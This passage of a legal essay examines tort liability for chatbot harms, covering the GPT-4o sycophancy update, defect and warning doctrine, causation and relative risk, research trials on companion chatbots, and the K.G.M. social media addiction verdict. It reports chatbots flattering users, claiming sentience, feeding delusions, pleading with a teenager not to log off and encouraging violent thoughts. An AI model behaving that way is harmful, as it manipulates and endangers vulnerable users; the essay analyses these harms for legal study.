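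The evidence is much weaker for people who used GPT-4o at other times. Plaintiffs in the consolidated ChatGPT suits complain of "sycophantic design", according to the National Law Review, and McGuireWoods describes claims that GPT-4o itself was defective. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o shows that OpenAI could undo a bad change, but not that the earlier version was safe or that anyone knew how to build a better one. To show that a better design was possible, claimants need other alternatives, such as a reliable way to end conversations about self-harm or pass the user to a person. The plaintiffs McGuireWoods describes allege that other services already had effective protections.

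### One bad answer, many users and no explanation

The update also raises the question of whether such behaviour is a manufacturing defect rather than a design defect. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released "a model that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A claimant could quote this to argue that the model departed from its intended design, and that they therefore need not prove an alternative design.

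A court would probably reject the argument that a chatbot has a manufacturing defect whenever it departs from the Model Spec. Tobriner described a manufacturing defect as a difference from the maker's intended result or from other units of the same product, and his example was the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A chatbot may also give a dangerous answer once in ten thousand times, but every user has the same model, with the same rate of bad answers. The Model Spec is also closer to a list of aims than to a blueprint. A car that fails to protect its passengers is not badly manufactured just because the carmaker aimed to protect them. If every missed aim counted as a defect, the company would be liable for every harmful mistake, and Tobriner did not want to make manufacturers insure against all injuries.

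A chatbot could still have a manufacturing defect. If a fault on one server switched off the crisis filter for a few thousand users, their chatbot would differ from everyone else's, much as a cracked bottle differs from the others in its batch.

Another difficulty is that one model serves many purposes. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that a single default personality could not suit them all. A filter that protects a suicidal teenager may also interrupt a novelist writing about suicide or a nurse checking an overdose threshold. Judges have dealt with this kind of conflict before. In one case Tobriner discussed, a car's fuel tank had exploded in a collision, and the court had to consider whether moving the tank would have created greater danger in more common accidents.

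Software has an advantage over cars here because the company can give different users different settings. It could apply a stricter filter to children, or only after someone has mentioned self-harm. This makes it harder to argue that any protection would spoil the product for everybody. But the company then has to identify the right users, and its mistakes are the false alarms in the worked example.

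The company may also be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer. OpenAI knew exactly what it had altered but could offer only an "early assessment" of changes that "may have played a part". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and design-defect law are hard to apply when an opaque process leads to harm and nobody can find a human error. The paper suggests liability without fault, modeled on the law of manufacturing defects.

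That would be a large change, and the existing tests can handle part of the problem. Under the consumer expectations test, a claimant does not have to identify the fault. Under the risk-utility test, lawyers can compare designs without knowing how the model works inside, by replaying similar conversations many times with and without a safeguard. This works best for protections outside the model, such as a crisis filter. Showing that different training would have prevented a particular reply is much harder, so claimants have good reason to focus on filters and hand-offs.

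### When a disclaimer is enough

A company may prefer to warn users about a danger instead of changing the design. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a claimant alleging a failure to warn must prove that the risk was known or knowable from generally accepted science, that it posed a substantial danger, that ordinary consumers would not have recognised it, and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

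A notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes therefore helps the company against the man with the medicines. The company can argue that he already knew about the danger or, if he did not, that the notice was his warning. He could answer that a general reminder is no use to someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong, and that the company should have told him to check drug combinations with a pharmacist. Whether a warning is adequate is usually a question for the jury. He would also have to show that a better warning would have made a difference, which is difficult if he ignored the notice for months.

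The same line barely helps the fifteen-year-old, because his harm did not come from false information. He needed a warning that people can become dependent on the app. A notice that the characters are fictional is more relevant, but it is much less effective if a character then tells him that it is real.

Companies will also find it hard to argue that the risk of dependence was unknowable. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that sycophantic behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. California law holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, so after that statement other developers would struggle to claim they did not know of the risk. The duty to warn continues for as long as people use the product, and a chatbot company can show every user a new warning overnight.

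Even a clear warning may not excuse a bad design. The comments on section 402A supported the view that a warning could make up for a flaw, but the 1998 Restatement rejects it. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on this conflict, quotes the newer text, which states that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which a man fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim after seeing a prominent warning with a picture of an explosion throwing someone into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. The warning did not protect the manufacturer, since other companies were already using a safer design.

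Under the Restatement, a warning is normally enough only where no reasonable design change would avoid the risk. Occasional factual errors may meet that condition for now, if nobody knows how to eliminate them from a general chatbot. The pleading messages that the boy's app sends when he tries to log off do not meet it, because the company could stop sending them.

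## Psychological injury and proof of its cause

If the fifteen-year-old convinces a court that the pleading messages made his app defective, he must still show that depression is an injury he can recover damages for and that the messages caused it. Courts have long resisted claims for mental injury because they doubted that such injuries were genuine and feared that one careless act could upset an unlimited number of people.

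### From physical impact to the Restatement

At early common law, a person could recover for fright or shock only after an intentional assault. Courts later let people with a physical injury claim for the mental suffering that came with it. Some then adopted the impact rule, under which a careless defendant pays for distress only if the claimant also suffered some physical contact. In *Philibert v. Kluser* (2016), the Oregon Supreme Court quoted a textbook's list of contacts that satisfied the rule, including a trifling burn, a trivial jolt and dust in the eye.

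Two brothers, aged eight and twelve, brought that case. They were on a crosswalk with the walk signal when a pickup truck ran over their seven-year-old brother and narrowly missed them. The lower courts dismissed their claim because the truck had not touched them. The Oregon Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the physical contact rule excluded real suffering and allowed claims where a bruise had nothing to do with the distress. By then only four states, including Oregon, still applied the rule to people who witness an injury.

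Other states adopted the zone-of-danger rule, which allows a claim by someone who was close enough to be hurt. New York still uses it. In *Greene v Esplanade Venture Partnership* (2021), the New York Court of Appeals let a grandmother claim as immediate family after she was beside her grandchild when an accident killed the child.

California abandoned that rule in *Dillon v. Legg* (1968). A careless driver had killed a child while her sister stood close by and her mother farther down the street. The court let both sue, because a mother's shock does not depend on how near she was to the car. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), the same court set firmer limits, allowing only close relatives to sue, and only if they were present and aware of the injury as it happened.

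The 2012 volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts arranges these rules in three sections. Section 46 continues an older rule on intentional harm, while sections 47 and 48 are new (Rabin 2009). Matthews (2009) discusses a draft in which the rule on careless harm, now section 47, was section 46. None of the three sections fits the boy's case well.

| Rule | What the claimant must show | The boy's difficulty |
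|---|---|---|
| Section 46 | Extreme and outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly caused severe emotional harm | He needs proof that the company knew the messages were hurting children, or ignored an obvious risk |
| Section 47(a) | Carelessness that put the claimant in danger of immediate bodily harm, and serious distress from that danger | The messages put him in no such danger |
| Section 47(b) | Carelessness in a type of activity, undertaking or relationship especially likely to cause serious emotional harm | Courts have no settled category for companion apps |
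| Section 48 | Sudden, serious bodily injury to a close relative, which the claimant perceived as it happened | Nobody else was hurt |

The plaintiff's best argument rests on section 47(b). The traditional examples are a telegram that wrongly announces a death and the mishandling of a corpse. A modern example is a hospital that loses a newborn. In each, the defendant took on a task in which a mistake would predictably devastate someone. A company that sells a teenager an AI companion as a devoted friend has arguably taken on such a task too.

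The objection is that too many people could sue. The Oregon Supreme Court used the Restatement's example of an airline that carelessly kills a celebrity. The airline can foresee that fans will grieve, but no court would make it pay them all. The objection is less persuasive for an app, because its users all have accounts, although there may be millions of them. Oregon also requires a legal source for the claim besides foreseeability. In one case, the source was a statute requiring police to arrest people who broke restraining orders. A statute requiring companion apps to protect children could perhaps also qualify.

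These are negligence rules, and strict liability may offer him less. Section 402A covers only "physical harm", so his lawyers would stress the months of lost sleep and any physical illness that followed.

### Why death and self-harm change the claim

If the boy cuts himself or takes his own life, the wound or death is a physical injury, and the effect of the messages on his mind is part of what caused it. The rules on emotional harm then mostly no longer apply. If he survives, he can claim for his mental suffering along with the wound. If he dies, his family can sue under the state's wrongful death statute.

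A company can therefore be liable for one suicide but not for a thousand cases of depression caused by the same messages. This is hard to defend as policy, but it helps explain which cases lawyers bring. By the end of 2025 there were at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, and seven of the ten people they concerned had died by suicide, according to Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026), in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*.

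A mother who finds her son's body has no claim under section 48 for her own trauma, because she did not perceive the injury as it happened. However, many wrongful death statutes compensate parents for the loss of a child's companionship.

### General and specific causation

Lawyers distinguish between general causation, which is whether a product can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation, which is whether it caused that harm in a particular person. Epidemiology, the study of disease in groups, mainly addresses general causation, as Green, Freedman and Gordis explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2011), a chapter of a manual written for judges.

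Courts have nonetheless used group data to judge individual cases. The usual measure is relative risk (RR), which is the rate of an illness among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people without the exposure. The probability that the exposure caused a given exposed person's illness is then:

(RR − 1) / RR

Imagine that 20 of every 10,000 non-users develop a certain illness in a year.

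- If RR is 1.5, 30 of every 10,000 users develop it. Ten of those cases are extra, so the chance that the app caused any one of them is 10 in 30, or 33 per cent.
- If RR is 3, 60 users develop it and 40 cases are extra. The chance is 40 in 60, or 67 per cent.

In a civil case the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, and the formula passes 50 per cent when the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2. Some judges have treated that figure as a threshold. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a list from Schachtman Law's defence-side blog, includes a 2001 decision in which a New York federal court excluded an expert's opinion and said that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above 2. A federal appeals court discussed the point in 2005 without deciding it.

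The formula can miss harm that comes early. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 people develop psychosis by age 30 whether or not they use a chatbot, but users fall ill five years sooner. Measured at 30, RR is 1 and the formula gives zero, though each user who fell ill lost five healthy years because of the chatbot. The manual for judges warns of this, and the American Law Institute repeated the warning. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate relative risk within shorter periods, which is a fair answer where they have the data.

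RR is also an average, and evidence about the individual can raise or lower the probability that the product caused the injury. A boy with no earlier symptoms who declined soon after the messages began, and improved when they stopped, has a stronger case than the RR alone suggests. Chatbot cases have an unusual advantage over asbestos cases because the conversation survives word for word.

The boy must also show that the *defect* caused his harm, so he needs to compare an app that sends pleading messages with the same app without them, rather than users with non-users. He does not need to show that the messages were the only cause. In California a defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, so a court can find against the company even if his loneliness also contributed.

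### What OpenAI's estimates can prove

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures on chatbots and mental illness. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15 per cent of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports 800 million weekly users, which would put these groups at about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

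These numbers are large, but they include no comparison with people who do not use ChatGPT. Some people in any population are suicidal or psychotic, so a service this big will have many such users. Whether 0.15 per cent is alarming depends on the base rate, which is the rate expected among similar people who do not use ChatGPT. The base rates below are invented.

| Base rate | Relative risk | Chance that ChatGPT caused a given user's suicidal planning |
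|---|---|---|
| 0.15 per cent | 1 | None |
| 0.10 per cent | 1.5 | 33 per cent |
| 0.05 per cent | 3 | 67 per cent |

OpenAI's figure is consistent with every row of the table. Even a true base rate would not show that chatbots cause crises, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. Counting suicides among users would not establish causation either. If ten people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, a harmless product with 800 million users would still have about 80,000 such deaths among them annually.

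It is also hard to measure how many users are ill. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its system flags possible psychosis or mania in 7 of every 10,000 users. If it wrongly flags just 4 healthy users in every 10,000, more than half of its flags are false alarms. It also misses some people who are ill, so the true number could be higher than 7.

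The figures are much more useful to claimants as proof of what OpenAI knew. A company that publishes an estimate of how many users may be planning suicide cannot easily call a suicide unforeseeable. The same post is also good evidence that an alternative design that gave better replies was possible by October 2025. Clinicians judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm. However, OpenAI measured only the replies, not what happened to users afterwards.

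### What the research has found

Researchers have run several randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance so that differences between the groups should come from the treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

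The trial's assigned conditions made no significant difference, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Defendants will cite the first result and claimants the second. The second is only a correlation, because the trial did not assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The trial also could not compare using a chatbot with not using one, because every participant used ChatGPT.

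A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), had some of its 183 participants talk to a companion chatbot for 21 days while a control group played word games. It found no overall effect on social health.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty of these assistants. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference was still there two weeks after people could use AI again. That group also saw more people in person, but mood and general well-being did not change measurably. Participants knew which group they were in. All of them were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the result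 may not apply to people who are strongly attached to a chatbot.

The most useful trial for a design claim is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which adjusted one model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 had a single conversation.

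People who used the relationship-seeking versions relied on the model more and felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale. Yet they enjoyed it less and less. People initially found these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap shrank to 4. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

This is close to the comparison the boy needs, since the study varied the model's design. It shows that a warmer design can cause attachment, but not that attachment leads to depression, and the participants were adults who talked with the model for a few minutes a day.

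Longer-term evidence exists for companion apps, but it is observational, meaning that researchers did not assign people to use the apps. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 users answered the second survey, and the study's statistical correction for dropouts cannot fully replace the missing answers.

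*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A separate AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. Conversations ran much longer after either side declared romantic interest or friendship.

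Such logs can help a jury decide one person's case because they show how a chatbot can feed a delusion step by step. They cannot be used to estimate relative risk, because the researchers recruited people who already believed they had been harmed, excluded logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well.

*DelusionEval* (2026) replays 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals and tests how current chatbots respond. The chatbots still show behaviours linked to such spirals. A claimant could run the same test with and without a proposed safeguard, which would help more to prove a defect than to prove that the defect caused the injury.

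None of this research measures whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide or psychosis, and trials of this size could not. If an illness affects 1 in 1,000 non-users a year and 2 in 1,000 users, the relative risk is 2, which is the legal threshold. By a standard calculation, a trial would need to follow about 23,500 people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Ethics boards would also object to deliberately exposing people to a suspected cause of suicide. A more practical study would compare the past chatbot use of patients with a first episode of psychosis with that of similar people who are well, and the companies hold much of the necessary data.

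There is therefore reasonably good evidence that design affects attachment, weak evidence that ordinary use harms mood, and almost no evidence on the worst outcomes. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early research suggests that chatbots may interact with existing mental illness, for example by encouraging delusions.

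These cases will depend heavily on expert witnesses. Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, tells Frances and colleagues that diagnosis should be straightforward but cause will be harder to prove, and compares the dispute to the long argument over cannabis and psychosis. He expects companies to argue first that excessive use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. A Los Angeles jury rejected such arguments in March 2026, in a case over whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young user. The European Union's new Directive lets courts presume a causal link in some cases.

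### Suicide as an intervening act

Even if the boy's family proves that the app contributed to his death, the company can argue that his suicide was a superseding cause, a later event that releases an earlier wrongdoer from liability. American courts traditionally treated suicide this way because they viewed it as a deliberate choice.

One of several exceptions applies when the defendant caused the mental illness that led to the suicide. Under section 455 of the second Restatement, a careless defendant is liable if the illness kept the person from understanding what he was doing or made the impulse impossible to resist. In *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), a surgeon killed himself about seven months after a car accident that had left him with seizures. A lower court had thrown out the family's claim, but New York's highest court held that the evidence was enough for a jury to blame the accident for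 the suicide, and it ordered a new trial. This exception fits a claim that a chatbot drove someone into psychosis better than a claim about a teenager who was sad but lucid.

Another exception covers those with a duty to prevent suicide, such as psychiatric hospitals and jails. Courts have been slow to extend it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that a church's pastoral counsellors had no legal duty to send a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. A chatbot company would compare itself to the pastors. If the logs show that the chatbot encouraged the death, the family could answer that the pastors had only failed to prevent one.

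The family's most promising argument is that a later act does not excuse a defendant when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct wrongful. For example, a locksmith who fits a useless lock cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar. If a chatbot is defective because it lacks a safeguard for suicidal users, then suicide is the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. The company will reply that this lets a claimant abolish the traditional rule just by describing the defect as a lack of suicide prevention. That objection has some force when the product is a word processor, but much less when it holds emotional conversations with people in crisis. Rinkerman reports that in May 2026 OpenAI began to offer a feature that can alert a friend or relative the user has chosen if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Offering this feature plainly shows that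 the company foresees the danger.

### The user's fault, earlier illness and violence

The company can also blame the user for getting around its safeguards, for example by telling the chatbot that questions about suicide are for a novel. In a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault, a jury that puts 40 per cent of the blame on the user cuts a $2 million award to $1.2 million. There is a good argument that the suicidal act itself should not count as fault. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient who had taken an overdose jumped from a hospital window. New Jersey's highest court would not let the hospital blame her, since it had a duty to protect her from herself. It is disputed whether a chatbot company has a similar duty to its users.

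An earlier illness can weaken a claim for distress alone more than a claim for physical injury. In a physical injury case, a defendant must take the claimant as he is, so a defendant who cracks an unusually thin skull pays for the whole fracture. If the claimant was already ill, the defendant pays only for making the illness worse. In claims for distress alone, courts commonly ask whether a reasonable person would have suffered serious distress, and the Oregon Supreme Court approved a rule that disregards reactions that are "wholly abnormal and unreasonable". A company could therefore use a lonely boy's history of anxiety to contest his claim for distress, but that history would help it much less in a claim over his death.

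When an AI user attacks someone else, the victim's injury also results from the user's own choice. In a case filed in December 2025, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother and then himself. Courts usually treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause unless the defendant had particular reason to expect it. In *James v. Meow Media*, a suit over a boy's school shooting, a federal appeals court concluded that the game and film makers being sued could not have foreseen his attack.

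A game maker doesn't hear the player's plans, but a chatbot receives them in writing, which makes its developer look more like the psychotherapist in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). The Supreme Court of California held in that case that a therapist who learns that a patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Moore and colleagues found that when users in the logs disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases, though this finding comes from the same 19 people.

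A duty to act on threats would again raise the problem of rare events. Most people who write about killing someone are venting, joking or working on a story, and a company that reported them all to the police would harm many innocent users. A duty not to encourage violence would not harm them this way, so a court could accept it more easily. The victim's family also has some advantages over the user's family, because the victim never agreed to the terms of use, ignored no warning and did nothing to get around a safeguard.

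## Trials over addictive design in social media

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that the design of Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health. Hers was the first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a verdict. The jurors had to separate the effect of the apps' design from everything else in a troubled childhood, as a jury would have to do for the fifteen-year-old on the companion app.

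### Two groups of lawsuits

Thousands of young people, along with school districts, cities and states, have sued the companies behind Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Many of the suits are grouped into two coordinated proceedings, a federal one managed by Judge Gonzalez Rogers and a Californian one managed by Judge Kuhl. In June 2026, the federal proceeding held about 2,400 suits and the Californian one more than 3,300, according to The American Bazaar.

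No court could try every social media addiction case, so the judges choose a few bellwethers, or test trials. In Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026), Eric Goldman says these trials are meant to show how likely the other claimants are to win and how much a winning case is worth.

### How a claim about scrolling reached a jury

The Californian claimants share a 300-page master complaint, which the Los Angeles County Superior Court summarised in its 2023 ruling. They allege that the apps deliver likes and other rewards at unpredictable moments because irregular rewards form stronger habits than regular ones, that endless feeds keep children in the app, and that notifications bring them back when they leave. They also list 22 alternative designs, including feeds that end, limits on session length and blocks at certain hours.

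Because Kuhl did not regard the platforms as products, she let the case proceed as an ordinary negligence claim, which she thought better suited to what she called a "course of conduct" towards users. The companies then argued that the harm came from other people's posts, for which Section 230 protects them from liability. In July 2024 Kuhl ruled on which features claimants could rely on and which were barred by Section 230.

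In late 2025 Meta, Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance asked for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The claimant, known as K.G.M., blamed infinite scroll, a feed that keeps loading posts as the user scrolls. Meta answered that this feature had only led her to watch content.

The Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused all three requests. Kuhl reasoned that a feature can harm users by driving them to keep watching, even if some of what they watch is also harmful. In her view, Section 230 does not bar a claim just because the injury would not have happened without other people's posts. She rejected Meta's free speech argument on similar grounds. She thought endless scroll did not resemble an editor's choice of what to publish because the alleged harm did not depend on what the videos were about.

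K.G.M. also needed evidence of causation. She testified that infinite scroll had harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, had contributed to her addiction. An expert witness, Bagot, had concluded that such features could cause the kinds of mental harm she described. The companies tried to exclude this evidence of general causation. Google called the causation issues "undeniably complex". Kuhl agreed, and treated the complexity as a reason to leave them to a jury.

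K.G.M. had evidence that a warning would have worked, which many claimants struggle to prove. Meta pointed out that she had never read Instagram's terms of service, so a warning there would have made no difference. But her expert on warnings had proposed large, prominent ones. Her mother also testified that she had learned of the dangers only from the television programme *60 Minutes*, and that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier. When the user is a child, a parent can supply the evidence that a warning would have worked.

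### The trial

K.G.M., whom her lawyers called Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) lists the features she blamed: infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. She alleged anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

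TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants. K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which executives discussed how addictive their products were for children. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified.

Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. The legal standard weakened this argument, since K.G.M. had to show only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm.

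YouTube compared itself to television and denied being a social media site. Its data showed that the plaintiff had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of about a minute a day since 2020. This was a serious answer to the complaint about infinite scroll, but less so to the complaint about autoplay. The average also leaves out her use of YouTube before 2020, which began when she was six.

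Kuhl told the jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos that K.G.M. had seen. Their task was to answer seven questions about each company, which appear in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and, in the same terms, in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026):

1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating the platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
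3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning or instructions on safe use?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming her?

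On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury answered yes to every question for both companies. Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed, but California requires only nine to agree. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent and YouTube 30 per cent. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. It awarded another $3 million of these, split the same way, so Meta owed $4.2 million in all and YouTube $1.8 million.

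### A negligence verdict

The word "product" does not appear in the seven questions, and jurors did not have to decide whether Instagram was defective. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute describes K.G.M.'s lawyers as treating the platforms like defectively designed goods. That was their strategy, but Kuhl had ruled out a product liability claim more than two years earlier. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* correctly notes this and argues that California should now extend product liability to social media features.

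Having to prove negligence put K.G.M. at very little disadvantage on her warning claim. Questions 3, 4, 5 and 7 closely match what a Californian claimant must prove in strict liability, and only question 6, on what a reasonable company would have done, adds a further requirement. The disadvantage was greater on her design claim, because under *Barker* she could have won without showing any carelessness, and the companies would have had to justify their design.

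She could do without strict liability because she had documents suggesting that the companies knew of the danger. Someone harmed by a mistake that no engineer noticed, such as the man with the two medicines, would have no such documents and would need strict liability much more.

### The refusal of a new trial

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. YouTube's lawyers argued that an attack on likes, notifications and curated feeds is an attack on speech, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). They also argued that punitive damages were unjustified because nothing showed YouTube believed its service was hurting children.

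Kuhl rejected both requests on 9 June 2026. She reasoned that Section 230 does not address a company's design choices, and noted that she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). She found substantial evidence that Meta's features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). K.G.M.'s lawyers quote her as also finding that Meta never gave adequate warnings and showed a "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026).

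A finding of "substantial evidence" means only that a reasonable jury could have decided as this one did. Another jury might have decided differently on the same evidence.

Meta filed notice of appeal in July 2026, and YouTube followed within a week (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*). Goldman, in *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, thinks the companies have several good grounds for appeal, including causation, Section 230, free speech and the use of product liability for intangible services. The product liability argument is the weakest, because Kuhl had already removed the product claims.

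The companies' best argument is probably that design and content cannot be separated. An endless feed of videos that bored K.G.M. would not have kept her watching, so the content must have been part of the cause. Kuhl replies that content and design can be separate causes. That is sound reasoning about causation, but jurors cannot easily ignore what a girl was looking at all day. Meta's appeal was still open in November 2026.

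### New Mexico and the other states

On 24 March 2026, one day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children. The jury deliberated for less than a day and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. Attorney General Raúl Torrez had sued in 2023, after his investigators went undercover to look into child sex trafficking on Facebook and Instagram. Witnesses from law enforcement and a national centre for missing children testified that Meta's reports of crimes against children were deficient, partly because the company relied too heavily on AI to moderate its platforms.

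Torrez sued under consumer protection law, so the state did not have to prove most of the five points of a product liability claim, such as that Instagram is a product or that a given feature made a given child ill. But the penalties punish the company and do not compensate the children. New Mexico won a second, much larger judgment in October 2026, when a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that this case concerned privacy on Facebook and that Meta expects to win on appeal.

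Most other states had joined together against Meta in the federal proceeding. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that the federal judge mostly denied both sides' requests for summary judgment and planned a trial with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind her. During jury selection, no prospective juror would call Facebook or Instagram safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*.

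Meta settled during the trial in late August 2026, before the jury could decide whether the company had hidden the harm to children. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change both platforms. A separate agreement with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement.

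### The settlements

K.G.M.'s case remains the only one of the test cases in the two proceedings to end in a verdict.

| Test case | Proceeding | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | Californian | Verdict of $6 million against Meta and YouTube in March |
| A Kentucky school district | Federal | Settled with all the companies in June, days before trial |
| A Florida teenager | Californian | Settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap in July, then dropped the case against Meta |
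| The states against Meta | Federal | Settled during the trial in August |
| S.J., 16, and K.D.B., 18 | Californian | Settled with all four companies by 2 November |

The cases of S.J. and K.D.B. came closest to a second verdict in the Californian proceeding. Both plaintiffs blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that began in childhood, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before the trial. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, after jury selection had begun. Snap settled the following Monday, the week opening statements were due. The terms are confidential.

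When a case settles, the remaining claimants lose the information a verdict would have given them. If all 3,300 Californian claimants won what K.G.M. won, the companies would owe about $20 billion. If half of them won half as much, the companies would owe about $5 billion. One verdict is not enough to tell which estimate is closer.

The settlements also do not show that the claims are sound. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, because it is hard to prove that a specific feature caused a specific person's harm. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win, because juries dislike them and a single verdict could be enormous.

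### What carries over to chatbots

People suing chatbot companies may not need product liability. The seven questions would work almost unchanged with a chatbot in place of Instagram, and Kuhl's reasons for preferring negligence also fit a chatbot well. K.G.M. also won compensation for injuries that were all mental, although courts have long been wary of such claims. Neither point binds another court, since both come from a single trial that is now under appeal.

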